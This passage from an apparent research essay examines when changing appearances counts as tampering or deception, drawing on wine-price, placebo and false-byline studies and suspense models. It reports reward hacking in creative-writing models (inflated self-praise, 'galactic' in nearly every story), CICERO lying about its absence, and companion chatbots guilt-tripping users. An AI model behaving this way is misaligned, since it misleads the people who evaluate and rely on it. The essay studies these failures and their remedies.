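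One of their examples of input tampering is virtual reality, which they describe as partly a way of fooling our own reward functions into responding as though our surroundings were more interesting than they are. This fits the definition if our pleasure in exploring is supposed to track real discoveries. But someone who puts on a headset to climb an imaginary mountain wants the illusion, and a headset that failed to produce it would be broken. Whether a change in appearances counts as tampering therefore depends on what the experience is for.

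### When changing how things look is the job

Much of the work in writing and design is changing Θ. A poet makes an ordinary kettle seem ominous. A web designer makes one button large and bright so that visitors notice it first. An intended range that allowed no such changes would rule out much of what poets and designers do.

If every change were allowed, nothing would count as tampering. Carroll and colleagues mention "roach motel" subscriptions, which are easy to start and much harder to cancel. Making the sign-up button bright and making the cancel button nearly invisible are the same kind of change to the page. To allow one and forbid the other, someone has to decide what visitors should always be able to find. For the charity's letter, the allowed changes might include cropping and flattering light but not a hired actor. Such decisions can be used in the theory of input tampering, but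 they have to come from outside it.

The diagram for a poem presents a further difficulty:

choice of words → poem → reader's impression → goal

In the installation task, the developer wanted a working program, and it could work whether or not anyone read the log. Here the goal can be reached only through the impression.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way to train a system so that it gains nothing by changing "delicate" parts of the world. A part is delicate if it is hard to say what we want it to be like and deliberate interference can easily do harm, as with a person's political beliefs. During training, the system's reward depends on what its action achieves, but it is calculated with the delicate part held at the value it would have had under some default action.

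Suppose we treat the mourners' feelings as delicate and score a eulogy by adding its accuracy to the comfort it gives. One eulogy scores 5 for accuracy and 8 for comfort, and another scores 5 and 1. If the default is a standard eulogy that gives 2 units of comfort, both now get 5 + 2 = 7, so the system has no incentive to write the more comforting one. A poem with no facts to get right would score 2 however good it was. Cutting every path through the evaluator's impression removes the incentive to make a good impression, whether by faking the result or by doing the task well.

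### Splitting the path

The alternative is to divide the path into parts and cut only some of them. A eulogy can comfort mourners through its rhythm, its images and the true memories it brings back, or through stories they wrongly believe. In a version of Farquhar and colleagues' idea adapted to this case, we would leave the first group of routes alone and hold the mourners' beliefs about the facts at what they would be if they were well informed. Let C(text, belief) be the comfort that a text gives to people with a certain belief. The reward is then

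C(text, what informed mourners would believe)

instead of C(text, what these mourners actually believe).

Suppose an invented story gives 8 units of comfort if the family believes it, but 3 if they know the writer made it up. A true story gives 6. The invented story scores 2 higher in ordinary training, but the true one scores 3 higher under the new reward. This holds even if we give truth no value of its own, whereas the formula for the embellished story needed a value v. But an invented story that comforts the family just as much when they know the facts keeps its full score.

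The calculation requires a way to tell which stories are true. Everitt and colleagues discuss basing an agent's reward on its own beliefs about the world instead of on what the camera shows. The agent that taped fake diamonds to its lens may still represent where the real ones are. Similarly, a system that invented a story may contain the information that it did so. This helps only if the program calculating the reward can read those beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent may learn beliefs that the program misreads.

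Separating the routes is also difficult in practice. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't measure the effect along a chosen set of paths once the effects last more than one step. One obstacle is that the same thing may lie on both a path we keep and a path we cut. Charm, for example, pleases readers directly but can also make them more trusting.

Even a perfect split would only remove the system's incentive to mislead people, so the system might still mislead them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore restrict their method to things that withstand accidental interference, which they compare to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure but survives careless handling. They hypothesize that people's political beliefs are fairly robust in this way.

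### The disclosure test

Holding a belief at its informed value amounts to asking what would happen if the person found out. So one can test an impression by telling people how it was produced, or imagining telling them, and seeing whether it survives. Susser and colleagues similarly reason that you would feel manipulated if you later learned why the friends had posted the articles.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose objection Susser and colleagues discuss, asks how much we would have to reveal. A government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets doesn't explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that it doesn't have to, because people can see roughly what the pictures are for and how they work. But if people learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the pictures so that smokers would switch to drinking, they would rightly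 feel manipulated. The test therefore concerns only the facts that would overturn people's ordinary assumptions.

Stage magic is a problem for the test. If the magician explains how the coin disappeared, the audience may lose its sense of wonder. Yet audiences don't object to being fooled this way, and most people would be annoyed with someone who whispered the explanation during the show. So an impression isn't necessarily counterfeit just because it fades when people learn how it was produced. We could instead ask whether they would object to the method. The magician passes this version of the test, and the charity with the child actor probably fails.

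Make-up usually passes both versions. People know that others wear it, and knowing this doesn't stop a face from looking attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about dressing up for a date, which shows little about how someone usually looks but hardly seems manipulative. The child actor's make-up is different, even if she wore the same make-up in a school play the week before, because donors have no reason to expect it.

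A novelist often has nothing to disclose. Readers of *Anna Karenina* weep even though they know Anna never existed. But they could be upset to learn that a book sold as a memoir was a novel.

Moving rhetoric is harder to judge. Suppose listeners learn that a speaker rehearsed every pause and chose each repetition for its effect. If they are less moved but still agree with the speech, their agreement didn't depend on the delivery. If they change their minds, perhaps the delivery had persuaded them rather than the argument. But the disclosure also influences them, because any technique sounds suspicious once somebody points it out. People may likewise reject a sound argument merely because they have learned that an opponent wrote it.

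Sometimes an evaluator can run the test more neutrally. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. A doctor can give both figures and see whether the choice changes, without accusing anyone of a trick. Similarly, a listener could read a plain summary of the speech beside the original.

The test can also be too lenient, because nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure don't have to be hidden to work. If a companion chatbot tells a user that it will be lonely when they log off, the user may know that this is meant to keep them talking, and stay anyway. Susser and colleagues would not call this manipulation. In their view, either the pressure is irresistible and therefore coercive, or the user has acted on a bad reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such tactics as fairly clear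 cases of manipulation, and describes a newer theory by Noggle (2025), in which the pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement. For the test to cover the chatbot, we would have to ask whether users think they should have stayed, as well as whether they knew why they did.

### Consent to an illusion

Someone who defends the magician will probably say that the audience consented to be fooled when they bought tickets, so a false belief that would be deception elsewhere is part of the service. Carroll and colleagues similarly hold that people who are aware of an influence and meaningfully assent to it are being persuaded, not manipulated. For example, someone could ask a recommender system to influence them to learn more mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that playing on the emotions in drama, or using misdirection in a game, may not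 be wrong at all.

Park and colleagues count it as deception when Pluribus, a poker program, bluffs its opponents into folding. Bluffing fits their definition, but poker players have agreed to be bluffed. CICERO, which Meta built to play the strategy game *Diplomacy*, is a less clear case. It made alliances and betrayed them, as human players do. Once, when another player asked where it had been during a ten-minute technical failure, it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. *Diplomacy* players accept that promises will be broken, but it is not obvious that they also accept false stories about who or what is playing.

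Consent therefore covers only certain illusions. A theatre audience agrees to be fooled about where a coin went, but not to have their wallets stolen. If the same performer charged a grieving widow and used the same tricks to convince her that her husband was speaking to her, the theatre audience's consent would be no defence. One way to set the intended range of variation for a poem or a page may be to allow only the changes in appearance that the audience has knowingly accepted. That would allow the headset but not the staged photograph.

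But people rarely state their terms in that much detail. Someone who asks a chatbot for a touching story about their grandmother may or may not expect it to make things up, and the chatbot would have to ask or guess. Consent also requires a choice that the system hasn't distorted. If a companion chatbot makes its users dependent and then gets them to agree to more of the same treatment, their agreement doesn't count as consent.

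The consent has to come from the audience, too. A paid rater who scores fundraising letters can't agree to a staged photograph on the donors' behalf. Raters who already know that the girl in the photograph is an actor can't easily report the pity that donors will feel, but raters can't say whether they would object to the staging until they know about it. A developer could ask each rater for a score, reveal how the picture was made, and then ask again.

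## Is an experience better if a false belief improves it?

A rater who learns that the starving girl in a charity's photograph is an actor will probably feel less pity, because the false belief had been producing part of it. Similarly, a wine may taste better to someone who thinks it is expensive, a dummy pill may relieve pain, and a poem may please a reader more if they think a person wrote it. Nozick's experience machine raises this problem for a whole life, but researchers can test smaller cases such as wines, pills and poems.

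### Wine with the wrong price

In *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness* (2008), Hilke Plassmann and colleagues gave 20 people sips of red wine in a brain scanner. According to Caltech's *Wine study shows price influences perception*, the volunteers tasted three wines but thought they were tasting five, priced at $5, $10, $35, $45 and $90 a bottle. The researchers served the $5 wine again as the $45 one, and the $90 wine again as the $10 one.

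The volunteers liked both wines better when told the higher price. The Economist's *Hitting the spot* (2008) reports that they rated the $90 wine less than half as good when they thought it cost $10. The scans showed more activity at higher prices in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region involved in experiencing pleasure. When the volunteers later tasted the wines without prices, they liked the cheapest best.

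Two of the researchers interpreted this differently. Baba Shiv told Stanford News, in *Price tag can change the way people experience wine, study shows* (2008), that price "can actually affect real quality". Antonio Rangel was more careful and told Caltech that the brain activity was the only hard finding. He found it hard to believe that people's experience hadn't changed too, but had no firm evidence that it had.

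Rangel also suggested why price might affect pleasure. Pleasure helps the brain learn what to repeat, and since better wines usually cost more, it makes sense for the brain to use price as a clue. On this theory, pleasure is partly an estimate of quality, and a false price makes the estimate wrong. The drinker enjoys the glass more but may learn to pay $45 for a $5 wine.

Later experiments also found that the stated price affects how pleasant people find a wine, but their results differ on whether a high price raises the rating or a low one reduces it. Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017), in *How context alters value*, gave 30 people identical wines at different stated prices, again in a scanner. Werner, Birkhaeuer and colleagues (2021), in *Price information influences the subjective experience of wine*, tested 140 visitors at a public event in Basel. The table shows average ratings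 of pleasantness. The two studies used different scales, so ratings can be compared only within a row.

| Wine | No price | Low price | High price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues, identical wines | 5.03 | 4.19 (€3) | 5.21 (€18) |
| Werner and colleagues, cheap wine | 2.53 | 2.53 (10 francs, true) | 3.04 (40 francs, false) |
| Werner and colleagues, expensive wine | 2.36 | 2.36 (16 francs, false) | 2.60 (65 francs, true) |

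In the scanner study, most of the price effect came from the low price making the wine less enjoyable. A host who didn't mention the price would have given guests nearly as much pleasure as one who lied about it. In Basel, people who weren't told the price enjoyed the wine no more than those told the true low price, and only a false high price increased enjoyment. That result is fragile because Werner and colleagues ran several comparisons without correcting for the number of tests. But an earlier experiment by Almenberg and Dreber (2011) found a similar pattern. Revealing a high price before the tasting raised ratings considerably, though only among women, and revealing a low price didn't reduce them.

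The Basel tasters also rated how intense each wine tasted. These ratings rose with the wine's true price and barely changed with the false one. The false price therefore seems to have affected how much people liked the taste but not how intense they found it.

### Dummy treatments, secret and open

A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient. *Active Albuterol or Placebo, Sham Acupuncture, or No Intervention in Asthma* (Wechsler et al., 2011) compared the effects of such treatments on how patients felt with their effects on the lungs. The study enrolled 46 patients, who each received four treatments in random order, several times over: an inhaler containing albuterol (a drug that opens the airways), a dummy inhaler, fake acupuncture and nothing. Patients didn't know which inhaler they had.

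| Treatment | Improvement patients reported | Increase in air breathed out in one second |
|---|---|---|
| Albuterol inhaler | 50% | 20% |
| Dummy inhaler | 45% | About 7% |
| Fake acupuncture | 46% | About 7% |
| No treatment | 21% | About 7% |

Patients felt about as much relief from the dummy inhaler as from the drug, but the dummy improved their breathing no more than no treatment did. A developer who trained a medical system on patients' ratings would have little reason to prefer the drug, even though someone whose airways stay narrow may be in danger while feeling fine.

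Patients with pain or nausea mostly want to change the feeling itself. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2010), in *Placebo interventions for all clinical conditions*, reviewed about 200 trials that compared placebos with no treatment. They found no important clinical effects in general, but some effects on what patients reported, especially about pain and nausea. They warn that it is hard to tell real relief from biased reporting, as when patients say they feel better out of politeness, and Rangel had the same problem with the wine.

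Relief may not require a false belief. Kaptchuk and colleagues (2010), in *Placebos without Deception*, studied 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome for three weeks. Half took pills that the researchers told them were inert, like sugar pills. The researchers also said that such pills had produced improvement in clinical studies through "mind-body self-healing processes". The other half had equally friendly consultations but no pills. At the end, 59% of the pill group reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of the others.

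People knew whether they were getting pills, so some of the difference may come from disappointment among those who got none. A larger trial by Lembo and colleagues (2021), with 262 patients, added a group who took a placebo without knowing what it was. On a 500-point symptom scale, the average improvement was 52 points without pills, 91 with the open placebo and 100 with the disguised one. The difference between the two placebos could easily be due to chance, so deception seems to add little, at least for this condition.

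### The wrong author

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, changed the stated author of a text without changing the text. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 ways. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 wrote its own versions of 30 of them. The researchers then showed pairs of passages to 556 people and 13 language models, and asked which passage fitted the intended style better.

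| Labels on the two passages | People choosing GPT-4's version | AI models choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3. Part of the effect on people may be due to Queneau's fame, because the labels named him. When the researchers repeated the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", they ran it only on the models, which were still strongly affected.

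The models also changed their reasons. In an exercise that retells the story in Cockney, one model dismissed GPT-4's version as standard English with some slang when the labels were correct, but found it "more natural and less forced" when they were swapped. An AI evaluator that can see a byline could therefore reward a system for claiming that a person wrote its work.

People were harder to sway when they could check a rule. In the exercise that bans the letter *e*, GPT-4 used it nine times. Only 18% of people chose GPT-4's version when it was labelled as human, compared with 39% when it was labelled correctly. The groups had just over 30 people each, so this reversal may be due to chance, but the false label clearly didn't lead most people to choose the text. The models chose it 64% of the time under the human label and 29% under the correct one.

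*The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (Marklová, Vinš and colleagues, 2025) measured enjoyment rather than judgements about style. In the study, 126 Czech readers each saw 16 pieces of poetry, some by published poets and some by GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model. They guessed who had written each piece and rated how much they liked it. Their guesses were right 45.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. On average, they rated the AI's poems 2.0 and the poets' 1.4. But the poems they believed were by humans averaged 2.3, and those they believed were by an AI averaged 1.0.

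This doesn't show that believing in a human author makes a poem more enjoyable, because Marklová and colleagues didn't change any labels. They point out that readers may have disliked a poem first and then attributed it to an AI. Haverals and Martin cite better evidence from research on music, in which listeners found the same composition less moving or skilful when they believed a machine had composed it.

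### When the facts are fixed

In the storytelling example, the chatbot could choose a true story or a false one, but a host with one bottle of cheap wine has no such choice. This difference changes what the formula for the true return implies.

Let T be 1 if the wine is expensive and 0 if it isn't, and let b be the guest's belief that it is expensive, from 0 to 1. The guest gets X from the taste alone and up to h more from thinking that the wine is expensive. If v is how much the guest values the wine's really being expensive, then

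G = v·T + X + h·b.

T is 0 whatever the host says. If the guest believes a lie, b rises from 0 to 1 and the true return rises by h, however large v is. Lying is then the optimal policy, and deceptive inflation as Lang and colleagues define it can't occur.

To object to the lie in these terms, we have to suppose that the guest cares about being right about the wine, as well as about the wine. Let c be the cost to the guest of being completely wrong:

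G = v·T + X + h·b − c·|b − T|.

The lie now changes the true return by h − c. If h is 3 and c is 5, lying leaves the guest 2 worse off than honesty would. The guest doesn't notice c and thinks the glass is worth X + v + 3, so the lie is deceptive inflation. If c is 1, the lie leaves the guest 2 better off and is the best policy again.

We can learn something about h from the wine experiments, but almost nothing about c. All 140 tasters in Werner and colleagues' experiment let the researchers use their ratings after learning that the prices were false, but the wine was free. They might have been less forgiving of a restaurant that had misled them about its prices.

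### What a kind adviser should disclose

Economists usually treat information as valuable because it improves decisions. To explain a guest's pleasure in an expensive wine or a patient's dread of a disease, they need a theory in which beliefs also affect welfare directly.

Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti (1989) introduced such a theory for games in *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality*. A player's payoff can depend on beliefs as well as actions, including beliefs about what other players believe. For example, someone may enjoy a gift more because they weren't expecting it. In an equilibrium, each player does the best they can given their beliefs, and those beliefs match how everyone behaves, so nobody is systematically fooled about what others tend to do. The three economists prove that a finite game of this kind has an equilibrium if payoffs vary continuously with beliefs.

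Lipnowski and Mathevet (2018), in *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, ask what an adviser should tell someone whose beliefs affect their own welfare. They assume the adviser wants only what is best for that person and commits in advance to a policy about what to reveal. The person knows the policy and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for adjusting a probability to new evidence.

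Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a doctor knows the test result. Let p be the probability that the patient assigns to having the disease after the consultation. The table gives three imaginary patients' average welfare.

| Welfare | Doctor says nothing | Doctor tells all | Doctor always says "healthy" and is believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 − 10p | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 − 10p² | 7.5 | 5 | 10 |
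| 10(1 − p)² | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |

All honest policies do equally well for the patient in the top row, because good news and bad news balance out. A doctor can cheer this patient up on average only by lying. The patient in the second row can bear uncertainty but not certain bad news, and is better off without the result. The patient in the last row finds uncertainty nearly as bad as the disease and should hear everything.

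Lipnowski and Mathevet's general method is to plot welfare against belief. The adviser should say nothing if the curve bends downwards throughout, and reveal everything if it bends upwards throughout. A curve that bends both ways may call for revealing part of the information. They also consider people who dislike information for its own sake but need it to make a decision. The adviser need only recommend an action to such people, so a doctor can say "take these tablets" and leave out the odds.

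In *The Supply of Information by a Concerned Expert*, Caplin and Leahy (2004) consider a doctor who doesn't know what kind of patient they have. In the model, welfare is a quadratic function of beliefs, and the patient has private information. A quadratic curve bends the same way everywhere, so with only two possible diagnoses, each patient is best off hearing either everything or nothing, and the doctor has to find out which.

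The promise to follow a rule matters in practice because a doctor who decides case by case will be tempted to share every piece of good news. Patients will then realise that silence means bad news, and the doctor can no longer protect anyone by staying silent. To prevent this, the doctor must sometimes hold back good news as well.

### A mystery with two suspects

Novelists hold back information because readers enjoy finding it out. Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, work out how best to do this for a reader who updates by Bayes' rule and knows the writer's habits.

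Suppose either the butler or the maid committed a murder, and the reader begins by thinking them equally likely to be guilty. Let μₜ be the reader's probability that it was the butler after chapter t. In this writer's novels, a bloody glove turns up in the butler's room 75% of the time when the butler is guilty and 25% of the time when he is innocent. A reader who sees the glove becomes 75% sure it was the butler. A reader who reaches the end of the chapter without seeing it becomes 25% sure. Each happens half the time, so the reader's average belief after the chapter is 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 25% = 50%, the same as before.

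This holds for any clue:

E[μₜ₊₁ | μₜ] = μₜ.

To see why, we can multiply the chance of each possible clue by the probability of guilt after seeing it, which gives the chance that the clue appears *and* the butler is guilty. The sum over all possible clues is the chance that the butler is guilty, which is the reader's present belief. So a reader who expects to be more suspicious after the next chapter should already be more suspicious now.

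The reader can still expect to change their mind *a lot*, and Ely and colleagues base their definitions on this. Suspense comes before a change of belief and depends on how much the next belief might vary. Surprise comes after a change and depends on how far the belief has moved. With μₜ(θ) as the probability that suspect θ is guilty, a story of T chapters gives

suspense = sum over t from 0 to T − 1 of u(Eₜ[Σ (μₜ₊₁(θ) − μₜ(θ))²])

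surprise = sum over t from 1 to T of u(Σ (μₜ(θ) − μₜ₋₁(θ))²),

where Σ adds up the suspects. The function u rises ever more slowly, so readers prefer several tense chapters to a single very tense one. In the standard version, u is the square root. With two suspects we can then follow the butler alone and ignore a constant factor. The suspense of a chapter is the standard deviation of the belief the reader will have at the end of it, and its surprise is the size of the change.

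The writer can create only a limited amount of suspense. If the book reveals the murderer by the end, the expected squared changes in belief always add up to μ₀(1 − μ₀), where μ₀ is the reader's belief at the start. Here the total is 0.25. In *The suspense budget*, a blog post about a spy novel, universalprior uses this result to explain why stories about superintelligence can fall flat. If a reader is 95% sure from the start that the machine will win, the total is less than 0.05, however unpredictable the machine's moves are.

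Because u rises more and more slowly, the writer should spread the budget evenly. Ely and colleagues' solution for a three-chapter book gives these numbers.

| After chapter | Probability that it was the butler | Chance that the chapter reversed the reader's suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% or 79% | No suspicion to reverse |
| 2 | 9% or 91% | 15% |
| 3 | 0% or 100% | 9% |

Plot twists become rarer and larger as the book goes on. Each of the three chapters has a suspense of 0.29, for a total of 0.87. Naming the murderer in the first chapter would give a total of only 0.5.

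Under the plan that maximises surprise, the reader's belief first moves to 25% or 75%. In the second chapter, it either becomes certain or returns to 50%, and the last chapter settles anything still open. Half of these books have a total surprise of 1. In the other half, the reader knows the answer a chapter early and the total is only 0.5. The writer needs those dull books because, if they were left out, readers would learn that an apparently obvious culprit never did it, and the twists would stop being surprising.

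Some evidence suggests that real audiences respond to these quantities. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) reports that the formula for suspense helped explain people's feelings in a task based on blackjack. Forrest, Tena and colleagues (2019), in *Unscripted drama*, analysed almost 50,000 minutes of television audience figures for English football and found that suspense and surprise both affected how many people were watching. But people also enjoy things other than suspense in a story. As universalprior notes, *Romeo and Juliet* begins by announcing that the lovers will die.

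### Withholding and deceiving

Mystery writers often lead readers towards the wrong suspect. After the first chapter of a suspenseful book, a reader who is 79% sure that the butler did it will be wrong in 21% of cases, so 79% is exactly the right level of confidence. The reader makes no error that anyone could have predicted from what the book has revealed so far.

A cheating writer could plant the glove in every book, whether or not the butler is guilty. The glove is then no evidence, and the butler is guilty in half the books. Readers who still believe the glove makes him 75% likely to be guilty overestimate the chance by 25 points on average. This gives a workable distinction between withholding and deceiving. Withholding changes *when* people learn something, while deceiving leaves them with beliefs that are wrong on average, given what they have seen.

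The same condition appeared in Lang and colleagues' analysis, where an evaluator who knows the agent's policy exactly makes no error on average. Both cases depend on knowing the other side's habits. Someone reading their first murder mystery doesn't know that the obvious suspect is usually innocent. A writer can also break a habit that readers rely on, which universalprior says adds suspense until the audience catches on.

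Training on readers' ratings could push a model towards cheating. If readers rate each novel separately, dull books get low scores, and the model learns to put a twist in every one. Readers who notice the habit will no longer be surprised, and the rest will be fooled on average. Ely and colleagues suspect that competition between human writers has a similar effect.

The distinction shows that a storyteller can give people the pleasures of ignorance and discovery without exploiting a false belief. The host with the cheap wine can't, because the guest's extra pleasure comes from a false belief and would disappear if the guest knew how the host labelled the bottles. The distinction doesn't settle whether deception is wrong, since being fooled about a fictional butler harms nobody and readers of mysteries have asked for it.

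### How the four answers judge these cases

| Case | Experience is one result among others | The impression is the outcome | A suitable judge's response is the outcome | It depends how the impression arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap wine with a false high price | Better if the pleasure outweighs the cost of being wrong | Better, if people really enjoy it more | No better, if the judge should taste without seeing the price | Objectionable |
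| Placebo disguised as a drug | Better for pain, but not for narrow airways | As good as the drug if it feels as good for as long | The patient is the best judge of pain, but not of lung function | Objectionable, unlike an open placebo |
| AI-written poem with a human byline | Better if readers enjoy it more and care little who wrote it | Better, if readers really enjoy it more | No better, and perhaps worse | Objectionable if readers care who wrote it |
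| Mystery that plays fair | Good | Good, but cheating is equally good if it thrills as much | Good, if practised readers of mysteries enjoy it | Good |

The answers differ most clearly on the wine. If the impression is the whole outcome, Shiv's remark about "real quality" is literally true, and a host who reveals the price of a cheap bottle makes the wine worse. A follower of Hume would call the price a source of prejudice and hide it from the judge. But hiding it doesn't settle which wine is better. In a blind tasting by Goldstein and colleagues (2008), which Werner and colleagues describe, experts enjoyed expensive wines more, while ordinary drinkers slightly preferred cheap ones.

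A byline's effect on readers is harder to dismiss as prejudice, because who wrote a text can be part of what it means. A love letter means something different if the sender's chatbot wrote it, although nobody needs to know who wrote a limerick. A false byline doesn't help a suitable judge with either kind of text, because the judge has to know the true author when authorship is part of the meaning and should otherwise read the text without a byline.

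People who count experience as one result among others can't judge the wine or the poem the same way in every case, because their answer depends on how much being wrong matters. Someone who eats out for pleasure may not mind being wrong about a wine's price, while a collector would mind very much. The open placebo is easier to judge, both for them and for anyone who applies the disclosure test, because patients seem to get most of the relief without the false belief.

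Nobody has found an honest alternative that works as well as the false byline. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, an honest label made people less likely to choose GPT-4's text. Omitting the label kept about half of the false label's advantage. But an unlabelled text is honest only if readers don't assume that a person wrote it. Someone who receives an unsigned poem from a friend will usually assume that the friend wrote it, in which case omitting the label has the same effect as a false byline.

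## Do first impressions and considered judgement part in writing and design?

A byline can change how people respond to a poem without changing its words, but training on people's responses does change the words. If the new words please careful readers as well as hurried ones, it matters little whose response a developer uses, and the four answers will rarely differ on writing or design. They will differ often if training produces work that impresses people at first and disappoints them later.

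A training score can be wrong in two ways. The reward model may wrongly predict what people like on a first reading, or it may predict this correctly when the same people would change their minds on a second reading. Experiments on AI writing clearly show the first problem. Evidence that readers misjudge writing is less direct and comes mostly from comparing ordinary readers with experts.

### Writing that praises itself

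A language model trained to write creatively may finish a story and then explain at length how well it has met the request, even if it hasn't. *Writing-Zero*, by a team at Alibaba, attributes this to reward models that give higher scores to long responses and self-praise. The team trained the same language model twice, once with an ordinary reward model and once with a new kind of judge.

The new judge reads two responses side by side, writes down what matters for the request, criticises both and scores each from 0 to 10. The team trained it on about 10,000 pairs with a recorded preference, rewarding it for giving the preferred response the higher score. During training, the writing model produces a group of responses to each request, and the program picks one at random as a temporary standard. A response earns 1 if the judge scores it above the standard and −1 if not. The standard rises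 as the writing improves because it comes from the model's latest responses.

In the table, WritingBench is a public test that a language model marks. The team's own test uses another reward model, which the team trained on preferences between responses to the same requests. The paper gives no unit for the lengths.

| Model | WritingBench | Team's own test | Length of response | Length of added explanation |
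|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.89 | 1.23 | – | – |
| Trained with the ordinary reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 | 1,872 | 417 |
| Trained with the new judge | 8.29 | 3.84 | 1,292 | 58 |
| A separate model trained on examples | 8.56 | 3.31 | 1,251 | 125 |

With the ordinary reward model, the explanations amounted to more than a fifth of the average response. Some responses also turned into largely unreadable gibberish, yet this model got the highest WritingBench score of the four.

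Gibberish is clearly bad, since it pleases neither hurried nor careful readers. The explanations are harder to judge because raters may like them. An explanation that points out a merit the rater would have missed resembles overjustification, while one that describes merits the story doesn't have is closer to deceptive inflation.

On a test set of creative writing, the ordinary reward model picked the response people preferred 64.7% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the new judge. But this test only measures how well a judge rates the kind of writing people have already compared. Training pushes a model toward writing that the judge overrates, so a judge can do well on the test and still be easy to exploit. The two training runs also used different learning algorithms, so the new judge may not account for all of the improvement.

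The new method's advantage looks smaller when people evaluate the results. The team trained another model both ways and had people compare the two versions in 166 cases. The evaluators preferred the version trained with the new judge in 28 cases and the other version in 18, and saw no difference in 120. A gap that small could easily be due to chance.

### What Reddit readers upvote

Reward models for fiction need many thousands of preferences, and paying expert readers for them is expensive. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) instead used votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like.

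Fein and colleagues paired stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with more votes as preferred. They left out stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs whose votes differed by less than 25%. Older stories had more time to collect votes, so they kept only pairs in which the newer story had more votes. The longer story had more votes in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length gave no advantage.

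This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. The best reward model trained on them matched the votes 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Training a judge to give its reasons before its verdict lowered its accuracy to 72%.

An upvote on a 550-word story is close to a pure first impression. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that humour, timing and the author's reputation can affect it. They read 50 of the story pairs and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or a clever punchline. In one 50-word winner, a singer bows to thunderous applause and then starts washing her hair.

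The reward model did much worse with new stories. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked out the best and worst. Readers preferred the story it rated best only 56.4% of the time, against 50% by chance. Choosing the top story out of 64 puts far less pressure on a reward model than training does, so most of its agreement with readers was lost before any training began. But stories by the same two models may also be too similar for readers to have a clear preference.

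### A galaxy in every story

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model for 200 steps on the scores of a LitBench reward model. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In a similar experiment on mental health counselling, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

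Their remedy adds penalties while training is under way:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model called GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent responses, with labels showing which ones the reward model scored above the average for their prompt.
2. GLM 5.2 looks for bad habits in the high-scoring responses and describes them in a sentence or two. A habit has to appear in responses to at least two prompts.
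3. A second check discards any habit that an existing penalty already covers. At most one new penalty joins the list each time.
4. A smaller language model checks every new response against the whole list. A penalty lapses when none of the responses in a step triggers it.

The reward for a response y to a prompt x is then

reward = r(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of listed habits found in y),

where r is the reward model's score. For fiction, the method found 15 habits, including pseudo-profound dialogue, sentimental epilogues and villains who are won over immediately. Another was a late twist that reveals hidden heroism. The readers' liking for twists, which Fein and colleagues had noticed in the votes, may have turned into a formula.

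| Task and reward | Reward model's score late in training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction, reward model alone | 12.19 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Fiction, with penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.5 |
| Counselling, reward model alone | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.80 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising after the benchmark score had started to fall. With penalties, the benchmark score peaked higher and fell little afterwards. The penalties don't eliminate habits that raise the reward model's score by more than half a point, because these still give a net gain. This may be why the most common habits in counselling never quite disappeared.

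Correcting the reward model itself was less successful. For counselling, Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to its training data, each ranking a reply with none of the bad habits above a reply with one. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one, and models trained with it still learned to exploit it, mostly in new ways.

Baldo and colleagues measure the true quality of fiction with a public benchmark that uses a language model as the judge, and they chose GLM 5.2, which also writes the penalties. Removing whatever GLM 5.2 marks down could therefore raise the scores it gives without making the stories better for readers. Two other judge models confirmed the improvement in counselling, but Baldo and colleagues report no such check for fiction.

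The reward model scored stories from the unpenalised training 1.26 higher on average. By the usual formula, readers would choose one of those stories about 78% of the time, but this was not tested with human readers. Someone who saw only one galactic adventure might well enjoy it.

GLM 5.2 can detect the repetition because it receives 32 responses at once. The smaller model that applies the penalties receives only one at a time, so it takes half a point off every story with a late heroic twist, even though an occasional one would do no harm.

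### Language models as critics

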